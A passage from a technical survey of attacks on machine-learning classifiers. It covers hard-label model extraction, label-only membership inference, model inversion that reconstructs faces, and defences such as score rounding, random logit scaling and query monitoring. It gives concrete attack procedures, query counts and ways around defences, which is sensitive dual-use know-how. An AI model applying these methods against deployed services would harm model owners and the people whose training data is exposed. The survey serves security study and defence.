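The method also assumes that the attacker can make every important neuron switch. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper. An attacker can freely choose the inputs to the first layer, but a deeper layer receives only the outputs of earlier ReLU neurons, which are never negative.

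Ito and colleagues call a neuron persistent if it is always on and dead if it is always off. For example, a second-layer neuron that computes h + 3, where h is the output of a first-layer neuron, is persistent because h can't be negative. An attacker can ignore dead neurons because they contribute nothing to the output. A persistent neuron affects every later layer but never causes a bend, so the attacker can't recover its weights directly. Leaving it out introduces errors that can stop the attack from continuing.

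Other neurons do switch, but very rarely. In trained networks, the number of queries needed to see some of them switch grew exponentially with depth. The polynomial bound assumes that a polynomial number of queries will find bends for any neuron, so it doesn't hold for these networks.

Ito and colleagues propose a remedy called cross-layer extraction, which recovers a persistent neuron's effect from the next layer. Suppose a third-layer neuron computes 2(h + 3) − 7, which simplifies to 2h − 1. It switches at h = 0.5, where the attacker can find bends. From these bends, the attacker can recover the combined expression 2h − 1, up to a common factor, but not the separate values 2, 3 and −7. The copy still gives the right outputs without them, as long as the persistent neuron stays on.

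### An extraction that used only labels

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first extraction of trained deep networks to use only labels at every step. They replaced the walks along the boundary with a calculation that needs no further queries.

The calculation compares the boundary's direction on the two sides of each bend. In the small example, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) where the neuron is off and (1.6, 0.8) where it is on. Only the second includes a contribution from the neuron's weights, which point along (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between the weights and the gradient is therefore 0.60 where the neuron is off and 0.89 where it is on. A single bend can give the wrong answer, because a neuron's contribution may also cancel part of the gradient. Over many bends, however, the cosine should vary more where the neuron is on, and the attacker can measure this variation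 from data already collected.

In deeper layers of trained networks, many neurons have similar weights, which hides the difference. Ito and colleagues correct for this by giving less importance to directions that the other neurons in the layer share. They tested this on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. With 50 bends per neuron, their method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, compared with 337 for the older walks. Both methods received exact measurements in this test.

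A complete attack has to handle measurement errors and groups of bends that appear to come from a neuron in the current layer but actually come from a later one. To test each candidate neuron, Ito and colleagues predict where else the boundary should bend if the neuron is real, then query the model there. If some of a neuron's weights are still missing, they search for bends where the relevant earlier neurons are on, or apply cross-layer extraction.

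They attacked four networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of only 16 neurons. Two classified digits, and the other two classified clothing images from a similar dataset called Fashion-MNIST.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Labels used | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
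| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were dead or nearly dead. For the hidden layers, the recovered weight vectors were within 0.00001 of the true ones after scaling both to length 1.

The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of random noise, not pictures. With weights this accurate, agreement on pictures is probably high too. It could be lower because Ito and colleagues counted a neuron as nearly dead if it was on for at most 1% of random inputs, and such a neuron may still respond to pictures of digits or clothes.

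The attack used nearly all of its queries to collect bends, at about 265,000 labels per bend. Each bend takes so many queries because the attacker has to measure the boundary's direction very precisely on both sides of it, one input component at a time. The attack used 20,000 bends for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six, so two extra layers of 16 neurons required about 20 times as many queries.

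These networks have only about 14,000 parameters. At the 2018 price and rate limit used for earlier attacks, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $13 million and take more than five years, and the 106 billion queries would cost about $250 million and take more than a century. An attacker who runs the model in an enclave on their own hardware would face neither the price nor the rate limit.

### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

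Two other papers from August and September 2026 removed different obstacles. Chen and colleagues sped up the grouping of bends. The older method tests each pair of bends with a slow calculation on about 2d vectors, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. One of their replacements uses only four vectors, the boundary's directions on the two sides of each bend. If both bends come from the same neuron, the two directions at each bend can be combined to give that neuron's weights, so the four vectors span at most three dimensions. Four unrelated vectors would normally span four.

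A second replacement uses each bend to calculate a vector nearly parallel to the neuron's weights, so comparing two bends takes a single vector multiplication. For 2,000 bends, this method took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older one.

Chen and colleagues then used only labels to recover, up to sign, the weights of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third layer of a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Recovering the second layer took about four hours, instead of an estimated two months. In a network with the same layer sizes as the one with 935,370 parameters, they recovered 238 of the 256 neurons in the second layer, but they still used exact gradients to find the bends.

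The faster grouping also allowed Chen and colleagues to attack convolutional networks with max pooling, a common design for images. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring results. Because all positions share the kernel, they could combine bends from different positions and didn't need several from the same neuron. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for reading digits, in 12.65 hours with 2.1 billion labels.

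The LeNet-5 result is one of the few that can be compared with a score-based attack. An earlier attack that used logits recovered the same two layers with 164 million queries, so the label-only attack needed about 13 times as many. The ratio depends heavily on the network and the method. For a smaller convolutional network, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.5 million queries with logits, while Chen and colleagues needed about 340 million with labels for a network of the same design.

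Another limitation of earlier attacks on convolutional networks is that they assumed the attacker knew the architecture. Liu and colleagues showed that the attacker can infer it from the recovered weights. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The patch size is the kernel size, and the spacing between patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Patches cut off at the edge of the image show that the network adds a border of zeros.

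This analysis works equally well on weights recovered from logits or from labels, and it uses queries the attacker needs anyway. It correctly identified the architecture of the convolutional layers in every network tested, but all of those networks were small.

### Assumptions behind the attacks

Ito and colleagues list the usual assumptions of label-only attacks on fully connected networks. The attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can submit any real numbers as inputs. The network computes with high precision, and all its hidden neurons are ReLUs. Knowledge of the layers and neurons may be the easiest assumption to drop, because methods for recovering the sizes of fully connected layers already exist.

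The freedom to choose inputs is harder to do without. A service that accepts ordinary image files receives each colour value as one of 256 levels and may reject anything outside the normal range. If the running example accepted inputs only in steps of 1/255, each binary search from 0 to 4 would end after about ten labels, and more queries along that axis could not locate the crossing more precisely. Extracting a deep network requires much finer measurements, because errors in one layer carry over into the next.

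Network size also limits parameter extraction. The largest network that Ito and colleagues extracted has about 14,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. Training a copy on the target's labels scales more easily to larger models, but the copy's weights may be quite different from the target's.

Biswas and colleagues combined the two approaches, starting from weights recovered with privileged access and training the rest on labels. On their two smallest artificial networks, the copies agreed with the targets on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. When they ran the sign step without access to the true weights, it recovered fewer correct signs, but the final agreement was still high. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that an attack has found the right parameters. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the copies agreed with the targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even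 with privileged access.

### What labels can never reveal

Even unlimited queries and perfect precision would leave some properties of the weights undetermined. Several changes to a network have no effect on its labels, and some also leave its probabilities or logits unchanged:

| Change to the network | Logits | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons within a layer | same | same | same |
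| Double a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and halve its outgoing weights | same | same | same |
| Add the same amount to every class's logit | different | same | same |
| Double every class's logit | different | different | same |

The first two changes hide nothing useful from an attacker, because the network still computes the same function. The third can't be detected from either probabilities or labels, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling every logit is the only change in the table that an attacker can detect from probabilities but not from labels.

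An attacker who only wants to flip decisions doesn't need the missing scale, because it doesn't move the boundary. To sell probabilities, the attacker would have to choose a scale some other way, perhaps by fitting it to their own labelled data. The copy could then give sensible probabilities, but the attacker couldn't tell from labels whether the target's score at (3, 2) was 0.917, 0.992 or 0.560.

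## Learning about the training data from scores and from labels

Not knowing the scale of the logits matters much less in membership inference, where the attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training set. The attacker compares records with one another, and multiplying every logit by the same factor does not change how the records rank.

### How confidence gives a member away

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, especially if they have overfitted, meaning that they have memorised details of the training set that don't hold elsewhere. The simplest score-based attack sets a threshold and labels every record with a higher confidence score a member of the training set. The attacker can choose the threshold using a shadow model, a surrogate they train on similar data so that they know which records are members.

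A single threshold doesn't account for some records being easy. Almost any model will be confident about a clear photograph of a truck, whether or not it was trained on that photograph. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, corrects for each record's difficulty separately. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe it as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models. They used 256, half trained with the record in question and half without. The attack converts each model's probability p for the correct class to log(p / (1 − p)), the logit in a two-class model, and fits a normal distribution to the values from each half.

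Suppose the record is (3, 2) from the running example. Shadow models trained with it give it logits around 2.6, and those trained without it give it logits around 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The target model's logit of 2.4 is then about 16 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

### The same question with labels

With one label per record, the attacker can check only whether the model is right, and call the record a member if it is. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. If half of the candidates are members, its accuracy is

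1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data) / 2

The gap attack can't separate a member from a non-member when the model classifies both correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore used HopSkipJump to measure how far each record could move before its label changed, and inferred that the records with the largest distances were members. Li and Zhang (2020) independently did the same in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*.

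In a linear two-class model, a record's distance from the decision boundary gives the same information as its confidence score. The distance is the absolute value of the logit divided by the length of the weight vector, which is the same for every record, so sorting records by distance also sorts them by confidence.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half of the time:

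| Training data | Gap attack | With scores | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas (patients) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shoppers) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack used HopSkipJump on the two image datasets, with 2,500 queries per record. On the other four datasets, it added random noise to each record 10,000 times and counted how often the label stayed the same. It was at most 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the score-based attack. Where it was more accurate, the most likely reason is that the score-based attack was weak, since an attacker with scores could also have measured each record's distance to the decision boundary.

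Li and Zhang used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and faces. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. On one CIFAR-10 model, the boundary attack reached 0.875 and a score-based attack 0.866. On one face model, the figures were 0.862 and 0.755. The score-based attack used only one shadow model and one query per record, so it was far from the strongest possible.

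In these tests, hiding the score increased the number of queries the attacker needed more than it reduced the attack's accuracy. Li and Zhang found that the attack improved little after 2,500 queries per record, though 131 were enough for an AUC of 0.82 on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the price at about 25 cents per record. That is cheap for one person's record, but checking 10,000 records at 2,500 queries each would take 25 million queries.

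Li and Zhang also described a transfer attack that never queries the target about the candidates. The attacker uses the target to label a separate dataset, trains a shadow model on those labels, and runs a score-based attack on the shadow model. This works to some extent even though the shadow model was not trained on the target's training records. On the CIFAR-10 model above, its AUC was 0.750, compared with 0.705 for the gap attack.

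Both teams tried their attacks on MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores but never changes the label. On the Purchase data, MemGuard cut the score-based attack from 86.1% to 50.0% and left the label-only attack at 87.4%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that the 50.0% was misleading, because an attacker who sees distorted scores still sees the label and can always use the gap attack, which scored 67.1%.

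### Where distance and confidence come apart

A record's distance to the decision boundary corresponds exactly to the model's confidence only in a linear model. In a neural network, the distance is roughly the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient, as in DeepFool, and the gradient varies between inputs. For example, two records in a two-class network may both have a logit of 2.4, and so the same confidence score of 0.917. If the gradient norm is 1 near one record and 4 near the other, their distances are about 2.4 and 0.6.

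Misclassified records are another exception. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the distance to zero for all of these records, whereas a score still distinguishes a near miss from a large error. If the correct answer is "positive", a logit of −0.1 gives it a probability of 0.475 and a logit of −3 gives it 0.047.

The labels a model gives to shifted copies of an image can also reveal information about the training data that the score of the original image doesn't. Many developers train image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture to reduce overfitting. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on copies shifted by up to five pixels, its accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the score-based and boundary attacks became less accurate, as expected. But an attack that shifted the candidate image in the same way, and checked which copies the model labeled correctly,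 became more accurate because the model had learned the shifted copies too. This attack takes only 21 queries. Score-based attacks can also query shifted copies, and LiRA does.

### Membership inference at low false-positive rates

The accuracies from 2020 apply when half of the candidates are members. Suppose instead that 100 out of 10,000 are, and that an attack classifies 88% of each group correctly. It finds 88 members but wrongly names 1,188 non-members, so only 7% of the candidates it names are members. Recent evaluations therefore measure how many members an attack finds while wrongly naming very few non-members, often one in a thousand.

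By this standard, the early label-only attacks nearly fail. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack found 0.3% of the members. Wherever the attacker sets the distance threshold, some non-members lie further from the decision boundary because they are easy to classify.

Peng and colleagues' attack, OSLO, sets a separate distance for each record, using surrogate models trained on similar data that doesn't include the record. The attacker perturbs the record just enough to make the surrogates mislabel it, then sends the result to the target. If the target still returns the correct label, the attacker concludes that the record was in the target's training data. For example, if the surrogates change their label about 2.0 away from (3, 2), the attacker might query (1.74, 0.32), which is 2.1 away.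 The running example still returns "positive" there, which is more likely if it was trained on (3, 2).

OSLO found 6.7% of the members with one query per record, while the boundary attacks in the same tests needed about 6,000. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on CIFAR-100 too, but on a different network. The table compares the results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last two columns, calculated from the true-positive and false-positive rates, give the share of membership claims that would be correct if 10% or 1% of the candidates were members.

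| Attack on a CIFAR-100 model | Members found | Correct, if 10% are members | Correct, if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the score | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Best label-only attack before OSLO | 0.3% | 25% | 3% |
| OSLO, labels | 6.7% | 88% | 40% |
| LiRA, scores | 15.8% | 95% | 61% |
| LiRA, less overfitted model | 3.1% | 77% | 24% |

Using a single threshold for every record does no better than chance, even with scores. So the early label-only attacks did badly here mainly because they treated every record the same way, not because they lacked scores. Scores still seem to help once the attacker adjusts for each record, since LiRA found more than twice as many members as OSLO, though that ratio is uncertain because the networks differed. For an attacker who wants few false positives, the main disadvantage of having only labels is now lower accuracy rather than extra queries,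 because OSLO eliminates most of those queries. OSLO does require training several surrogate models, but LiRA requires far more.

The last row of the table shows how much LiRA's success depends on how the developer trains the model. Jebreel and Sánchez retrained the models with standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied copies of the images, which barely changed accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, these measures cut the share of members that LiRA found from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet cut it further, to 0.5%, and made the model more accurate.

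The original CIFAR-10 model classified 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones correctly, so the gap attack would have been right only 53% of the time. But the model's average loss was 71 times higher on new images than on training images. An attacker could therefore see a much larger difference between the two sets in the confidence scores than in a count of right and wrong labels.

LiRA's results also depend on a threshold that a real attacker can't set so precisely. When Jebreel and Sánchez used shadow models to set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model averaged 0.033%. If 1% of candidates were members, about two thirds of the records LiRA flagged would be members. When they repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, LiRA often flagged different records. They didn't test label-only attacks, but they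 expect attacks weaker than LiRA to do no better.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, go further and call membership inference a weak threat under realistic conditions. They reviewed 13 attacks and asked whether each worked on a competitive model that wasn't overfitted, used reasonable resources, and was right about at least 95% of the records it identified as members when 10% of candidates were members. None met all of these conditions.

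The 95% requirement is strict. An insurer or a blackmailer might act on much weaker evidence, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain inferences can provide leads. Members are also not always rare among the candidates. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies, but not which one. Still, the review gives good reason not to treat the 2020 accuracies as a measure of the risk from a well-trained model.

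Attackers face a related problem with language models that return only text, because they see the words but not their probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier label-only attacks mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, although they reached about 0.7 in some tests. Attacks that used logits scored up to 0.83. According to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), a newer method called PETAL estimates the missing probabilities from how close in meaning the model's words are to those in the candidate text.

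### Model inversion with scores

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct a typical input for a class. If the classes are people, as in a face-recognition system, the result may show what a person in the training set looks like. The attacker needs only the name of a class, whereas an attacker using membership inference starts with a complete record.

With scores, the attacker changes an input to raise the probability of the chosen class. This works like a targeted evasion attack, except that the input need not stay close to an original image. *Robust Privacy* (2026) credits Fredrikson and colleagues with formalising the attack in 2015 and showing that it could recover recognisable faces from confidence values alone.

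However, a high probability doesn't guarantee a typical input. In the running example, the logit keeps rising in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If both inputs must lie between 0 and 5, the climb ends at (5, 5) with a probability of 0.998, even if no training record was near it. In deep networks, changing the image directly to raise the probability tends to produce blurry images with little private information. Later attacks therefore train an image generator on public faces and search only among the images it can produce. The search changes the generator's input, a list of numbers called a code.

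### Model inversion with labels

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, replaced the search for a high probability with a search for a code whose surroundings all keep the target label. Their attack works as follows:

1. It generates random faces until the model gives one of them the target label.
2. It picks 32 random codes at a distance R from the current one, generates a face from each, and queries the labels.
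3. If some of the faces have other labels, it averages the directions that led to them and moves the opposite way, provided that the new face keeps the target label.
4. If all 32 have the target label, it increases R by 30%. It then repeats the process from step 2.

In the running example, suppose the attack starts at (1.5, 1) with "positive" as the target label and tests four points, one on each side at distance R = 1. Only (1.5, 0) is "negative", so the attack increases b, which is 37 degrees from the direction in which the logit rises fastest. The attack takes larger and larger steps away from the boundary, whereas HopSkipJump takes a similar average but stays beside the boundary.

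Kahla and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate classifier recognised the right person in it. None of the targets appeared in the public pictures used to train the generator.

| Collection of faces | With the weights | With scores | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 82.0% | 1.7% | 75.7% |
| PubFig83 | 62.0% | 2.0% | 66.0% |
| FaceScrub | 48.0% | 0.5% | 35.7% |

The attack in the middle column trained a network to turn scores back into images. Kahla and colleagues suggest it did so badly because it had no face generator, so its result doesn't show that scores are useless. The comparison with the white-box attack is more informative, and the label-only attack came within 7 percentage points of it on CelebA. The choice of public faces for training the generator mattered more than the level of access. With a generator trained on a different collection, success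 rates on CelebA fell to 48.3% for the white-box attack and 46.0% for the label-only attack.

Codes farther from the boundary tended to produce more typical faces, up to a point. On CelebA, the success rate rose from 23% for codes that had reached a radius of 2 to 80% at a radius of 12.55, then fell to 70% at 16.31. Kahla and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the radius when the boundary is curved. Only a fifth of the targets reached a radius of 16.31, so the fall may partly reflect differences between those people and the rest.

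In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), Ye, Zhu and colleagues used distance more literally as a substitute for confidence. They estimated the median distance of a set of records from the decision boundary, converted it into artificial score vectors, and trained a network to reconstruct records from those vectors.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes a later attack, LOKT, that uses the target's labels to train an image generator and a classifier together rather than to guide a search. This turns the label-only problem into a white-box one. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that LOKT beat earlier label-only attacks by more than 15% on several benchmarks and used queries more efficiently.

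The number of queries required is still the main obstacle. Kahla and colleagues needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, or 3 to 4.8 million for the 300 people they targeted in CelebA. *From Head to Tail* (2025) notes that existing label-only attacks, including LOKT, can take millions of queries and need at least one image with each target's label to start. With only 2,500 initial queries, many people's labels are never returned in a large system. The paper's attack therefore tries to expose as many people as possible with few queries, rather than a chosen person, and concentrates on those whose labels the classifier returns most often for the generated faces.

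## Defences that withhold, blur or monitor the output

A model's owner can move the decision boundary or make it harder to find. Adversarial training moves the boundary by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the predicted label. This makes attacks harder at every level of access, including white-box attacks such as PGD. It also requires more computation during training and, according to *Random Logit Scaling*, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

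Other defences leave the boundary unchanged but change what an attacker can learn about it. If the owner of the running example removes, rounds or distorts its scores, the nearest "negative" input is still 2.4 away from (3, 2). The value of such a defence depends on how much harder it makes the attack and how much honest users lose.

### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. The best-known case is defensive distillation, from 2015. Developers trained one network, then trained a second on the probabilities that the first returned. During training they divided the logits by a constant, such as 20, before applying softmax. They stopped dividing when they deployed the second network. That network had learned logits that gave sensible probabilities after the division, so the undivided logits were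 far too large.

If the running example's logits were 20 times larger, the point (3, 2) would have a logit of 48. Its probability would differ from 1 by about 10⁻²¹, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that difference, so the fast gradient sign method would compute a gradient of zero, which would give no direction for the attack to move in. The decision boundary would still be the line 0.6a + 0.8b = 1.

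Brendel and colleagues tested a distilled network on MNIST. The one-step gradient attack failed, but the Boundary Attack found perturbations of similar size with and without the defence. The median squared change was 0.0042 with it and 0.0036 without it, a difference of about 8% in l2 norm. Distillation multiplies the logits, which doesn't change the labels, so it can't mislead an attacker who uses only labels. An attacker with the weights could also have avoided the problem by using the gradient of the logit instead of the loss.

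This episode is over, but it is still a good reason to also run a label-only attack against any defence that seems to defeat gradient-based attacks.

### Removing the scores

Tramèr and colleagues called removing the scores the most obvious defence against model extraction. For linear models with several classes, this raised the number of queries a hundredfold, to an average of 26,000. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the attacker's bill would have risen from about 3 cents to $2.60. For small neural networks, copies made from an average of 108,200 labels agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker who wanted a better copy would still save money compared with paying for predictions.

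Tramèr and colleagues also suggested that services stop answering incomplete queries. Amazon's service accepted inputs with missing features and treated each missing feature as zero, which let an attacker isolate the parameters of one feature at a time. They used this to copy a model trained on census records with 1,485 queries, for 15 cents.

Some honest users need the scores. A developer may want a stricter threshold than the default, and a doctor may want to act only on confident predictions. Some systems also use a small gap between the top two classes as a sign that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Refusing incomplete queries also hurts honest users whose records have gaps.

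### Rounding the scores

Rounding is a milder version of the same defence. Extracting the running example took three queries, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the service rounds its scores, the same calculation gives these parameters:

| Decimal places | Scores returned | Parameters recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2689, 0.4013, 0.4502 | 0.600, 0.800, −1.000 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.589, 0.794, −0.995 |
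| 1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.442, 0.847, −0.847 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |

When scores are rounded to two decimal places, every recovered parameter is within 2% of its true value. Even with one decimal place, the direction of the weights is only about 9 degrees off. Rounding to a whole number leaves 0 or 1, which in a two-class model is just the label.

Tramèr and colleagues found similar results for larger linear models. Rounding to four or five decimal places did not hinder extraction. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than training a copy on labels alone. At the time, BigML already rounded to five decimal places, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

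Rounding protected some decision trees more, because the attack on them used the score to tell leaves apart, and rounding makes two leaves more likely to have the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but two were still fully exposed until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding the confidence scores had no effect on regression trees, because the number they predict usually identifies the leaf by itself.

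Most honest users would hardly notice if a service rounded its confidence scores to two decimal places, but such slight rounding does little to hinder attacks on linear models.

### Randomising the scores

*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, proposes multiplying all the logits by a random positive factor m, with a new m for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes. With m between 0.5 and 10, the score for (3, 2) could be anything from 0.769 to almost 1.

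This especially disrupts random search, which keeps a change only if the score improves. Suppose m is 0.5 when the attacker first queries (3, 2), so the service returns 0.769. The attacker then tries (2.9, 1.9), which is closer to the boundary. Its score will be lower than 0.769 only if the new m is below 0.531, a chance of about 1 in 300. One low draw of m can therefore make the search reject almost all later proposals, even those closer to the boundary.

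The defence's developers tested it on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. They compared it with three defences that add random noise:

| Defence | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Square Attack succeeds | NES succeeds | SignHunter succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Noise added to the input | 2.1 | 75.5% | 83.8% | 52.2% |
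| Noise added to the logits | 2.2 | 87.8% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Noise added inside the network | 0.2 | 77.5% | 79.6% | 58.0% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 57.8% | 24.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 48.5% | 56.9% | 21.4% |

With the wider range, Square Attack took an average of 14 queries when it succeeded, compared with 74 without the defence. It seems to have succeeded almost immediately or not at all, as one would expect if early lucky draws stop its progress.

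An attacker can try to average out the noise by repeating each query. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the narrower range of m, Square Attack succeeded 40.5% of the time with one query per step and 55.5% with ten. Averaging was more effective against light input noise, raising the success rate from 56.8% to 82.7%.

An attacker may do better by cancelling m than by averaging, which is possible with three or more classes because the same m multiplies every logit. If the logits are 3, 1 and −1, the gap between the top two is half the gap between the first and the third, whatever m is. That ratio falls to zero as the input approaches the boundary between the top two classes, so the attacker could use it in place of the score. This requires the service to return several scores with enough digits, which the paper's threat model allows.

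The attacker can also ignore the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that it doesn't stop label-only attacks, but argues that these need thousands of queries. That argument is out of date for untargeted attacks, since DPAttack needed an average of 180 queries and always succeeded under the same limit against the same type of network. An attacker facing random scaling would do better with a label-only attack than with Square Attack. Distorting the scores also did nothing to stop label-only membership inference.

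Honest users still get the right label but a less reliable score. The paper measures this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10 the error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. If m can be as large as 1,000, more than 99% of queries at (3, 2) would return 1.0000 to four decimals, so the service would still appear to provide a score, but it would carry almost no information.

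An older defence called AAA distorts the scores without randomness. It adjusts them so that the attacker's loss rises in places where it should fall, which traps attacks that only take steps that lower the loss. It also made the scores slightly better calibrated. But because the distortion is always the same, an attacker can learn to work around it. In the random scaling paper's tests on CIFAR-10, changing Square Attack to reverse direction after ten failed steps in a row raised its success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

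### Randomising the label

The defences above don't affect label-only attacks because they never change the label. A service could disrupt these attacks by occasionally returning a wrong label. In the binary search between (3, 2) and (0, 0), the first query, (1.5, 1), returned "positive". If the service had returned "negative", the search would have continued between (1.5, 1) and (3, 2), where every input is "positive", and ended near (1.5, 1), far from the boundary. If a service flips 5% of its labels at random, about 40% of ten-label searches will include at least one wrong label.

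Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJump to handle this. Their attack replaces the binary search with a statistical one, which assumes that the chance of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line from the wrong-label input to the original:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z))

Here x is the position on the line, z is the position of the boundary, s is how sharply the label changes there, and ε is the rate of random errors. The function σ is a logistic curve. Each iteration works like this:

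1. The attack starts with a wide range of possible values for z, s and ε. It queries the position whose answer should reveal the most about them, updates their probabilities and repeats.
2. It stops when further queries on the line would save no more than the same number of queries in the next step.
3. It uses its estimate of the noise to calculate how many probes it needs for a gradient estimate as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise.
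4. It takes a step in the estimated direction, as HopSkipJump does.

For simple random flips in a two-class model, step 3 multiplies the number of probes by 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Each wrong label cancels a correct one, so the useful part of the average shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size, and the number of probes needed to restore the lost precision grows with the inverse square of that fraction. The factor is 1.23 when 5% of labels are wrong and 1.56 when 10% are. To make the attacker use 25 times as many probes, the service would have to get 40% of its answers wrong.

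Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on 500 MNIST images, replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. The last two columns compare each attack's median perturbation with its own result without noise:

| Attack | Median queries, no noise | Median queries, 10% wrong | Perturbation, 5% wrong | Perturbation, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 27,560 | 27,551 | 34 times larger | 34 times larger |
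| HopSkipJump | 12,844 | 13,108 | 3.5 times | 6.0 times |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | 38,532 | 40,813 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| PopSkipJump | 14,270 | 17,931 | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |

Randomly wrong labels therefore ruin attacks that aren't designed to handle them, but PopSkipJump needed only about a quarter more queries. With 5% of labels wrong, it used 17,856 queries. The defender loses much more, because one in every ten or twenty answers to honest users is wrong.

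Less crude ways to randomise the label include adding noise to the input, cropping it at random or switching off random parts of the network, so that the label varies mostly near the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PopSkipJump reached about the same distances against these defences as HopSkipJump did against the undefended model. The number of queries it needed depended heavily on the amount of noise, and at the highest levels an attack could take a million.

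Part of the difficulty is that HopSkipJump places its probes extremely close to the boundary. If the label changes gradually from mostly "positive" to mostly "negative", probes on either side return almost the same mixture of labels. PopSkipJump places its probes much further from the boundary, where the labels on the two sides differ more.

Returning random labels can also reveal more than always returning the same label for a given input. If the service picks each label at random according to the model's probabilities, an attacker who sends (3, 2) a thousand times will get "positive" about 917 times, and so learn the score to within about 0.01.

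### Looking for similar queries

Stateful detection monitors the inputs and leaves the output unchanged. Query-based attacks, unlike most honest users, send long series of nearly identical images. The detector keeps a record of past queries from all accounts and checks new queries against it for close matches.

Comparing every new image with millions of old ones would be slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore reduce each image to a short fingerprint:

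1. Blacklight rounds the colour values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, which removes most tiny changes.
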